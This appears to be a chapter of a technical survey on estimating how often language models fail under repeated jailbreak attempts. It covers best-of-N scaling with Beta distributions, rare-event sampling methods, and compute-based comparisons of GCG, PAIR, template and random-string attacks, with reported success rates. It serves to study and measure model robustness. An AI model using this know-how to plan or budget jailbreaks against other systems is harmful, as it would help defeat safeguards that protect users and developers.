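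Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1 each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times, without edits, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. That average is consistent with very different success rates over ten attempts. If the model always complied with the same six requests and always refused the others, at least one of ten attempts would succeed for about 10% of the requests. If every request had a 9.7% chance of success on each attempt, that figure would be 64%.

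## Estimating rare failures from random samples

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 randomly changed inputs, drawn independently, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate on such inputs is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. A rate of 1% would produce this result only once in about 23,000 tests of this size, so the tester can rule that rate out. A rate of one in 10,000 would produce it 90% of the time.

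The customary upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. For *n* tests, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes all *n* random tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure per million uses would take three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

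The bound holds only if the tests are independent. If the 1,000 inputs are 20 changed versions of each of 50 seeds, and every seed either always or never fails, the tester has run only 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6%. A judge that misses a fifth of all failures also raises the bound, from 0.3% to nearly 0.4% for 1,000 independent tests.

The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, and doesn't limit how often an adversary who searches will find a failure. In the earlier example of a text with 1.14 million versions, only one of which made the classifier fail, 1,000 random draws would miss that version 99.9% of the time, but greedy search could find it in 570 queries.

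### Seeds that differ in difficulty

A tester who tries each seed many times needs more than an average failure rate, because some seeds fail almost at once and others hold out for thousands of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this spread with a Beta distribution. Let θ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given seed. Across seeds, the density of θ is proportional to

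θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive numbers that the tester estimates from data. A smaller α means more seeds with a chance near zero, and a larger β means fewer seeds that fail easily. The average chance is α/(α + β).

A seed with chance θ survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)^*N*. Multiplying the density by this factor only raises the exponent of (1 − θ), so the result has the same form, with β + *N* in place of β. The area under the original curve is Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions and equals (*n* − 1)! for a whole number *n*. Dividing the new area by the old one gives the share of seeds that survive all *N* attempts:

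[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + *N*)/Γ(α + β + *N*)].

Because Γ(*x* + 1) = *x*Γ(*x*), adding 1 to an argument near *N* multiplies the gamma function by about *N*, and adding α multiplies it by about *N*^α. The second bracket is therefore close to *N*^−α when *N* is large, and success at *N* attempts is approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · *N*^−α.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4. The average chance is then 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, and the constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69. The table compares these seeds with a set in which every seed has the same 9.1% chance.

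| Attempts per seed | Success, seeds differ | Success, seeds all alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 100% |

These figures come from the exact ratio of gamma functions. The approximation is within half a percentage point at 100 attempts, but at one attempt it gives a meaningless negative number.

The two columns diverge because the easy seeds break first. Among seeds still unbroken after *k* attempts, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + *k*), which falls from 9.1% at the start to 0.38% after 100 attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken seeds by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Breaking 95% of seeds takes about 6,600 attempts per seed, and breaking 99% takes about 370,000.

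Hughes and colleagues had already found in their best-of-N experiments that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as *a* · *N*^−*b*. When the success rate is close to 1, its negative logarithm nearly equals the share of unbroken seeds, so the two laws agree, with *b* equal to α and *a* equal to the ratio of gamma functions. At a success rate of 50% they differ, since the negative logarithm is 0.69 and the unbroken share is 0.5.

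The derivation also has a precedent outside security. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used a Beta distribution to explain why the failure rate of language models falls as a power law when they make repeated attempts at difficult tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) then proved that a distribution of single-attempt success rates, Beta or not, produces a power law with exponent *b* if and only if its density behaves like θ^(*b*−1) near zero. If every seed had at least a 1% chance of success per attempt, for example, the unbroken share would shrink at least as fast as 0.99^*N*, which eventually falls much faster than any power law.

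A straight line on a logarithmic plot is therefore weak evidence for a Beta distribution. Extrapolation is also risky because, by the theorem, success at very large *N* depends on the seeds with the smallest chances, and the tester has seen few or no failures on those seeds.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The simplest forecast takes each seed's observed success rate per attempt and applies the formula for independent attempts. If none of a seed's first 100 attempts succeeded, this method estimates its rate as zero and predicts that no later attempt will succeed. By the rule of three, however, the rate could be as high as 3%, which would make a success within 1,000 attempts practically certain. Any seed with even one success in 100 attempts gets a forecast of nearly 100%. The overall forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the share of seeds that had already produced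 a success within 100.

Feng and colleagues instead fit α and β to the number of successes on each seed, using a likelihood that accounts for chance variation in those counts. To predict the share of seeds still unbroken after a larger number of attempts *N*, they multiply the share unbroken after *n* attempts by (*n*/*N*)^α. For random text changes against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, about 23% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts. With a fitted α of 0.37, a tenfold increase in attempts should reduce that share by a factor of 2.3, to about 10%.

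They tested the method on the 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models and two automated judges. The first attack is Hughes and colleagues' random text changes. The second, ADV-LLM, is a language model trained to write strings to add to the end of a request, and the third, Jailbreak-R1, is a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests. They collected 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true success rates, then drew 100 of them for each forecast. The table gives the results for one of the judges, HarmBench's own classifier.

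| Attack and model | Simple forecast | Beta forecast | Measured at 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Random text changes, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

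Across all 12 combinations, the Beta forecast was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and the simple forecast by 12.04. The paper's abstract also gives 1.66 for the Beta forecast, which matches the individual results, but its introduction gives 1.25. Five of the 12 combinations had success rates above 98%, which left little room for the forecasts to be wrong. Without those five, the Beta forecast was still much more accurate, with an average error of 2.3 points compared with 17.2 for the simple forecast.

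Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous than overestimating when a developer is deciding whether a model is safe. The largest error was for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini with the second judge, where the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. It fitted worst where unusually many requests either almost never succeeded or almost always did. It also implies that every request eventually succeeds, whereas a filter might block some of them every time. Feng and colleagues propose an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. But 100 unsuccessful attempts cannot distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in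 1,000 attempts, so π is hard to estimate from the data that the forecast uses.

The forecast also includes the judge's mistakes, because the method models the attack, the target and the judge together. After 1,000 attempts with random text changes on Llama 3.1, the measured success rate was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. An accurate forecast of either figure could still be a poor estimate of how many requests actually produced harmful answers.

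More seeds usually help a tester more than more attempts per seed. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with 1,000 seeds and ten attempts each. The real requests gave a similar result on a much smaller scale. Ten attempts on each of 80 requests led to an average error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.46 for 20 attempts on each of 40 requests. (The paper puts the total at about 8,000 attempts in both cases, but the products are 800.)

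Feng and colleagues also predicted how many attempts an attack needs to reach 95% success. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The first two predictions are short extrapolations, and the third is not an extrapolation because it falls within the 200 attempts sampled. Longer extrapolations are very sensitive to α. In the worked example, changing α from 0.4 to 0.3 while keeping the success rate at 100 attempts fixed roughly quadruples the attempts needed for 95% success.

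### A change of ranking at 15 attempts

On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than ADV-LLM at one attempt but overtook it at 15, according to the HarmBench classifier. By 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A tester who tried each attack only once per request would have picked ADV-LLM, even though it does worse for an attacker who can make 15 attempts.

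The fitted distributions explain the change. For ADV-LLM, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44, so the average chance of success is 27%, but it is very unevenly spread. Many requests succeed almost every time and many almost never do. For random changes, α is 0.37 and β is 2.14. The average is only 15%, but fewer requests have a chance near zero. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by 2.3 for random changes and by only 1.4 for ADV-LLM. (In one passage, the paper says that a smaller α makes success rise faster, which contradicts its own formula.)

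The fitted curves cross at about nine attempts, whereas the observed curves cross at 15, so the model reproduces the reversal but not its exact location. ADV-LLM was trained against Llama 3 8B and received no feedback from GPT-4.1-mini, so the reversal does not show that random mutation beats a search guided by the model under test. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to Llama 3 8B, ADV-LLM's average chance of success was about 68%, and random mutation did not catch up within 1,000 attempts. Jailbreak-R1 also stayed ahead of random mutation on GPT-4.1-mini, with nearly 100% success at 1,000 attempts.

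Rankings of models can change in the same way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 unedited harmful requests to several models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%.

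### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Fitting the Beta model requires some observed failures. If the tested model fails on one random input in a billion, even a million tests will probably yield none. Several methods use feedback from the tested model to find such rare failures, then correct for the resulting bias to estimate how often the model would fail on purely random inputs.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multilevel splitting. For a classifier, the score might be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so the model fails when the result reaches zero. The procedure has four steps:

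1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Keep the top tenth, and set a threshold at the lowest score among them.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply together the shares kept in each round.

If five rounds each keep a tenth of their inputs and a final round keeps 30%, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^5 × 0.3, or three in a million. Estimating a failure rate ten times lower takes only one more round, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many inputs. The random search is guided towards failures, but multiplying the shares corrects the estimate for that guidance.

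Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties that the network was supposed to satisfy, formal verification had shown that 172 could be violated. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per property missed the violations of eight of these. Splitting found violations of all 172, and each run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for plain sampling. Both methods correctly reported no violations of the other 328 properties.

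The method assumes that the small random steps explore the whole region above each threshold. When they don't, the copies stay clustered around a few survivors, which biases the estimate. Keeping half of the inputs in each round instead of a tenth also biased the estimate. Small colour photographs needed more steps than handwritten digits. The method can completely miss a failure surrounded by low-scoring inputs, just as a greedy search misses a pair of word swaps that help only in combination.

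Webb and colleagues warn against relying on their measure if there is an effective adversary. In that case, the nearest failure may matter more than the share of inputs that fail, and it may lie in a region so small that random sampling would almost never reach it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a language model's answers to one fixed prompt. The method generates many answers in parallel and periodically sorts the unfinished ones into groups, for example by the model's internal states. It copies answers in small groups and removes some from large ones, adjusting the answers' statistical weights to compensate.

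Suppose two of 100 unfinished answers fall into a promising group, so together they represent 2% of the probability. The method replaces them with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.04%, and the model continues each copy separately. If five of these turn out harmful, and no answer from the other group does, the estimate is 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, although poor groups make it noisier. Unbiased means only that the estimate is right on average over many runs. Plain sampling is also unbiased, but when the true rate is one in 100,000, an estimate from 1,000 samples is zero 99% of the time and at least 100 times too high otherwise.

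### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more frequent, and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain word appears, and the word appears in one in 100,000 inputs from the original distribution. If a tester inserts the word half the time, half of the samples fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002, and the average over all samples is the correct 0.00001.

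In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of code. The target outputs were tokens that the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. That many random inputs have about a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output at least once.

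Both importance-sampling methods used gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. One treated each position in the text separately and did better on the smaller models. The other used a guided random walk through whole texts and did better on the larger models, probably because the outputs of larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

A third method, which did not search for failures, recorded the model's final internal state on random inputs and split each state into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target. The method assumes the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling was more accurate in the experiment, but all three methods beat plain sampling.

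Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that triggers the output, because the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a given output. The search would fail, but we could still estimate the probability of a given output by treating the hash's output as random.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. The results were much the same when they used the squared error of the logarithm instead.

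Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no such adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tended to give estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu added a version of multilevel splitting that works on the model's internal states. When the score penalized errors in either direction about equally, this splitting method did best on two of the three models and tied with recombination on the third. When the score penalized underestimates far more, recombination did better because its errors were usually overestimates.

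The new method moves through internal states according to a distribution fitted to typical ones. Some of its estimates were far too low where that distribution fit extreme states poorly. Its errors also varied more between target tokens.

These experiments all used single tokens and small models. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters. They sampled from a version of each model that gave harmful answers more readily, then reweighted the results to match the original model. This matched the accuracy of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

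### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

When *N* is large, success at *N* attempts over a set of seeds depends on the hardest seeds. A developer with millions of users often needs to know instead how likely the most vulnerable of those users' inputs is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts this from a few hundred test queries.

The method first measures each query's probability *p* of producing the unwanted behaviour, which the model's output probabilities can reveal even when *p* is tiny. It then converts *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extending the line gives an estimate of the worst query's score in a much larger set. Extreme-value theory predicts a straight line for one broad family of distributions known as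 the Gumbel type.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log *p* by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a forecast of 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries, or about one in 460, and dividing once more gives 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, or about one in 60.

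Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fit to the ten highest scores.

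The forecast relies on only ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set, and a small set may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The longest forecasts covered less than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while a popular chatbot receives billions. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which stops being true once attackers adapt their queries to the model's answers.

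## Comparing searches by the computation they use

Success at *N* attempts doesn't account for how much computation each attempt uses. Suppose a random change takes 1 unit of computation to make and test, and makes the model fail 1% of the time. A targeted search takes 200 units per seed and succeeds on half of the seeds. The search succeeds 50 times as often per attempt, but finding a failure takes an average of 200 ÷ 0.5 = 400 units with the search and only 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 units with random changes. Random changes therefore find four times as many failures with the same amount of computation.

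In general, let a random try cost *r* and succeed with probability *p*, and let a targeted search cost *t* and succeed with probability *s*. Random changes are cheaper per failure if *r*/*p* is less than *t*/*s*, which means

*p* > *s* · *r* / *t*.

With the figures above, the break-even value of *p* is 0.5 ÷ 200, or 0.25%. If random changes make the model fail less often than once in 400 tries, the targeted search uses less computation. When random changes practically never succeed, as when trying to get a speech model to transcribe white noise as a chosen sentence, almost any search that works is worth the computation.

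The value of *p* also falls during a test, because the easy seeds break first. In the previous section's example with a Beta distribution, the average chance of success was 9.1% on the first try and 0.4/(4.4 + *k*) after *k* unsuccessful tries. The first failures took about 11 units of computation each. After 156 tries per seed, random changes have broken 78% of the seeds at an average of just under 70 units per failure, and the chance on the remaining seeds has dropped to 0.25%. From then on, the search uses less computation per failure than random changes do, provided that it still succeeds on half of the remaining seeds. Those seeds are probably harder for the search too. If it breaks only a fifth of them, it needs 1,000 units per failure, and random changes use less computation until about the 396th try.

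### A bound from software testing

Böhme (2023) recalled in a talk that software testing researchers had noticed this trade-off 30 to 40 years earlier, when simple random sampling sometimes found more bugs in a limited time than the method that should have been most effective. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), Böhme and Paul worked out how slow a systematic method can be before random testing overtakes it.

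One analysis of software testing divides a program's possible inputs into *k* groups, where the inputs in each group either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. A random test uses one unit of computation and draws from all inputs, so it may land in a group that an earlier test has already covered. An idealised systematic method never repeats a group, but it has to analyse the program first, so each of its tests uses *c* units. Both methods try to cover groups that together contain a share *x* of all inputs.

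If the groups are equally large, the systematic method needs *xk* tests, which cost *cxk* units. After *n* random tests, the expected share covered is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*, or about 1 − e^(−*n*/*k*). That share reaches *x* when *n* = −*k* · ln(1 − *x*), so the two methods take equally long if

*c* = −ln(1 − *x*) / *x*.

This gives 2.0 for *x* = 80%, 2.6 for 90%, and 4.7 for 99%. A method that never wastes a test is therefore less efficient than random testing if it is five times slower.

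For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an upper bound on *c* of 1/(e*x*(1 − *x*)). For *x* = 90% the bound is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds, or random testing is expected to reach 90% first. For 99% the bound is 37, but it is loose. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, simulated programs with 1,000 groups and found that the true break-even at 99% never exceeded 7.

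If the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time and the errors are in small groups, a systematic method can be much slower per test than random testing and still match it. In one simulation, most of the groups were tiny and random testing found fewer than three of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors in the same time.

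Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to the other method once the expected number of random tests needed to reach a new group exceeds *c*. With equal groups and *c* = 5, it switches when random tests have covered 80% of the groups. In the simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both. The switch after 156 tries in the earlier example follows the same rule, with seeds in place of groups.

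Several of the assumptions behind the bound don't hold for language models. Nobody knows which inputs belong to which group, and similar inputs may behave differently, as Hughes and colleagues' audio tests showed. The theory also assumes that each input either always fails or never fails, which isn't true of a chatbot at temperature 1. Treating the random numbers used in the chatbot's sampling as part of the input would fix this. Uniform sampling of inputs is also unsuitable, since nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish.

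A bigger difference is whether the targeted method uses information about where the errors are. Böhme and Paul's systematic method doesn't. It avoids repeats but picks each new group at random. A gradient or an output score guides the search towards failures, which can help far more than avoiding repeats. But gradient searches often return to the same weakness, as Huang and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Böhme and Paul also exclude methods that look for a single failing input, and most attacks on language models look for just one. The factor of 4.1 therefore doesn't apply to these attacks, though testers can still compare how much computation each method needs for the next discovery.

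### Random token strings and a gradient search

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the success of both kinds of search varied with the attacker's computation. They trained language models as classifiers for six tasks with two possible answers each: recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations with an AI assistant, picking the more harmless of two such conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and deciding which of two words was longer. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. A seventh task used harmful requests and chat versions of Qwen2.5.

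Both attacks add ten tokens to the end of a text. The random attack draws ten new tokens for every try and stops when the model first gives a wrong answer or after 1,280 tries. The gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeatedly improves one string. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, runs the model on 128 candidates and continues from the best.

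Howe and colleagues estimate computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Running a model forwards takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, and running it backwards takes about four. Computing a gradient requires both, so it takes as much computation as three forward runs. A GCG step takes as much as 131. In the comparison of model sizes, GCG had ten steps on spam, film reviews and passwords, equivalent to 1,310 forward runs, about the same as the random attack's 1,280. On the other three tasks GCG had only two steps, so the random attack could use nearly five times as much computation.

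Random strings are a serious baseline when the budget is 1,280 tries. If one random string in 1,000 changes a model's answer to a text, the attack will find such a string 72% of the time. On the two conversation tasks, the models were only 59% to 71% accurate, so many of their correct answers were probably close to guesses, and a random string could easily have changed them.

For all the attacks, success rose smoothly with computation. Howe and colleagues fitted the curves with

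log10(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = *a* · log10(κ) + *b*,

where ρ is the success rate and κ the computation. Ten times more computation multiplies the odds of success by 10^*a*. With a slope *a* of 0.5, for example, it would raise a success rate of 10% to 26%. The slope measures how fast extra computation pays off, but which attack is ahead at a given budget also depends on *b*.

A single straight line only approximates the curve for random strings. While success is rare, doubling the number of independent tries nearly doubles the success rate, so the slope starts near 1. Once most seeds have broken, the slope approaches the exponent α from the previous section, which was 0.37 for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted slope therefore depends on which part of the curve the tester measured.

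On spam and film reviews, larger Pythia models generally had flatter curves under both GCG and the random attack. On the two artificial tasks, model size made almost no difference to GCG's slope, but the random attack's slope typically fell with size on passwords and rose with size on word length. Howe and colleagues plot the two attacks in separate graphs and give no figures for the random one in the text, so the paper doesn't quantify the gap between them at equal computation.

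Training with random strings shows more directly that the two attacks find different failures. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models to resist random strings, then attacked them with GCG. GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and fell less on larger ones. The researchers suspect that small models learn to detect odd endings, which helps them a little but adds nothing to what larger models already do. A developer who trained only on random strings could easily overestimate how safe a large model had become.

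Their graphs often show the attack's computation as a fraction of the computation originally used to train the model. One millionth of that amount was enough for GCG to succeed on half of the spam examples with Pythia. After a small amount of training against GCG, the same fraction gave a success rate of less than 10%. All Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so an equal fraction means an equal number of attack steps. An attacker who pays for computation sees a larger difference between models, because each step costs more on a larger model.

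### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the same accounting to chatbots in *Risk Under Pressure*. They run an attack on each harmful request for up to ten steps and stop when a judge model marks an answer as harmful. They then plot a risk-compute curve, which shows, for each step limit, the share of requests on which the attack succeeded (the risk) against the average computation per request. The computation for 50% risk is the average at which the curve first reaches 50%.

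Suppose each step takes 10 teraFLOPs, or 10 trillion operations, and the attack breaks 30 of 100 requests at the first step and 30 more at the second. After the first step, the curve is at 10 teraFLOPs and 30% risk. Only the 70 unbroken requests need the second step, which raises the average computation per request to 17 teraFLOPs and the risk to 60%. The risk first passes 50% at this step, so the computation for 50% risk is 17 teraFLOPs.

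The table compares three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests. It gives computation in teraFLOPs, with the success rate within ten steps in brackets. One attack picks one of eight handwritten templates at random at each step and applies it to the original request. It uses no feedback except to stop when it succeeds. The other two are PAIR, a rewriting method, and GCG.

| Model | Random templates | PAIR | GCG |
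|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Tulu 3, trained on example answers | 52.4 (50%) | Not reached (42%) | Not reached (31%) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Not reached (36%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with safety training | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

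On the smallest model, all three attacks succeeded on 99% of requests, but GCG needed more than twice as much computation as the templates to succeed on half of them. The templates needed the least computation to reach 50% on every model. On the ordinary Qwen3 model, PAIR succeeded on more requests within ten steps than the templates did, although its steps used more computation. The templates needed little computation because the people who wrote them already knew how to get past refusals. Random typos or characters contain no such knowledge, so these results don't predict how much computation they would need.

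Safety training lowered PAIR's success rate on Qwen3 from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the model had trained on attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings don't resemble.

The absolute compute totals may not be reliable. According to the paper, the judge has eight billion parameters and reads 1,800 to 2,200 tokens on average, so by the paper's own formula one call should use at least 29 teraFLOPs. Many of the printed totals are lower, so either the token counts or the totals must be wrong.

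Counting the judge's computation also changes the comparison between attacks. For a target with seven billion parameters and texts of typical length, the paper's formulas imply that a GCG step takes about 53 times as much computation as a template step if only the target's computation is counted, and about six times as much if the judge's is included. The judge uses the same amount of computation whatever the size of the target, so including it also makes attacks that use little computation look less sensitive to model size. This probably explains part of the difference between the templates, whose computation rose 2.8-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, and GCG, whose computation rose 20-fold.

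Ten steps is also very few for GCG, which originally ran for 500, so "not reached" means only that the attack didn't reach 50% in those ten steps. More computation does not always help, however. Ehghaghi and colleagues also optimised strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3. The risk rose quickly at first, then levelled off at 15%.

### What the gradient adds

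Unlike Howe and colleagues' random-string attack, GCG uses a gradient, keeps the best of the candidates it tests, and changes one token at a time instead of starting afresh. The gap between the two attacks therefore reflects all of these differences together. To isolate the gradient's effect, a tester has to replace the gradient with random numbers and leave the rest of the search unchanged.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) came close to doing this in *TROPT*, an open framework that lets researchers swap the search method while keeping the model, the goal and the permitted text the same. They compared 14 methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each method tried to find a 20-token string that made a compliant opening more likely for 15 harmful requests, from three random starts each. Every run could use at most 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, about as much as one full run of GCG. They ranked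 the methods by the lowest loss each reached.

PAL, a variant of GCG, had the best average rank, about 3. GCG averaged about 4.5, and RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, averaged about 5. Differences of less than 1.48 ranks could be due to chance, so RAL was about as good as GCG but clearly worse than PAL.

RAL is a guided random search, because it measures the loss of each candidate and keeps the best. Unlike PAL, it doesn't use the gradient, and it tests 32 candidates per step instead of 128. On the same budget, it can therefore take about four times as many steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of testing fewer candidates per step from the effect of removing the gradient, but running RAL with 128 candidates would.

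The method based on *HotFlip* makes the single swap that the gradient ranks highest, without first checking the loss, and it came last by a significant margin. Chan and colleagues' results on GPT-2 also suggested that a search does poorly when it relies on the gradient without testing swaps.

The gradient also takes little computation, equivalent to three of the 131 forward runs in a step with 128 candidates, or about 2%. A tester who has the model's parameters should therefore use it even if it improves the choice of candidates only slightly. Leaving it out helps an attacker without the parameters because the search then doesn't need them, although RAL still needs the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen opening.

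The rankings changed little when Ben-Tov and Sharif cut the budget to a third or a tenth, and PAL stayed first even at a thirtieth. Methods that build a string token by token did relatively better on small budgets, because they improved quickly and then stalled. Methods with lower losses tended to produce more harmful answers. Ranks show only the order, though, so a gap of two ranks might reflect a large or small difference in success.

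All 14 methods use feedback, including Random Search, which makes random changes and keeps those that lower the loss. The benchmark therefore shows how much the gradient adds to guided random search, but it has no random baseline without feedback, such as the one Howe and colleagues used.

In another experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif placed optimised strings inside a human-written template and tested each string on 100 new requests. Every string scored above 60% for harmful answers. When they replaced the strings with a row of exclamation marks, which required no optimisation, they found that most of the success came from the template. Without this control, readers would have attributed that success to the search.

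### What a fair comparison reports

Yoo and colleagues compared word searches by the number of queries, which works well when every query takes about the same computation or a provider charges for each one. When searches differ in their use of gradients, helper models or judges, readers also need to know how much computation each search used. The table gives details for the three studies in this section. The query counts for Howe and colleagues are calculated from their settings.

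| What to report | Howe and colleagues | Ehghaghi and colleagues | Ben-Tov and Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed edits | Tokens added at the end | Templates, free rewriting or added tokens, depending on the attack | Tokens added after the request, without special or non-ASCII tokens |
| Size of the change | 10 tokens | No common limit | 20 tokens |
| Seeds | Texts that the model had classified correctly | 200 HarmBench requests, each run 10 times | 15 requests, each with 3 random starts |
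| Attempts | 1,280 random strings, or 2 or 10 GCG steps | Up to 10 steps | As many steps as the budget allows |
| Queries to the model | 1,280 for random strings, about 260 or 1,290 for GCG | One answer per step, plus 128 candidates for GCG | Varies, with 32 candidates per step for RAL and 128 for PAL |
| Computation | Forward and backward runs, often as a share of training | Target, helper model, gradient and judge, averaged per request | At most 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per run |
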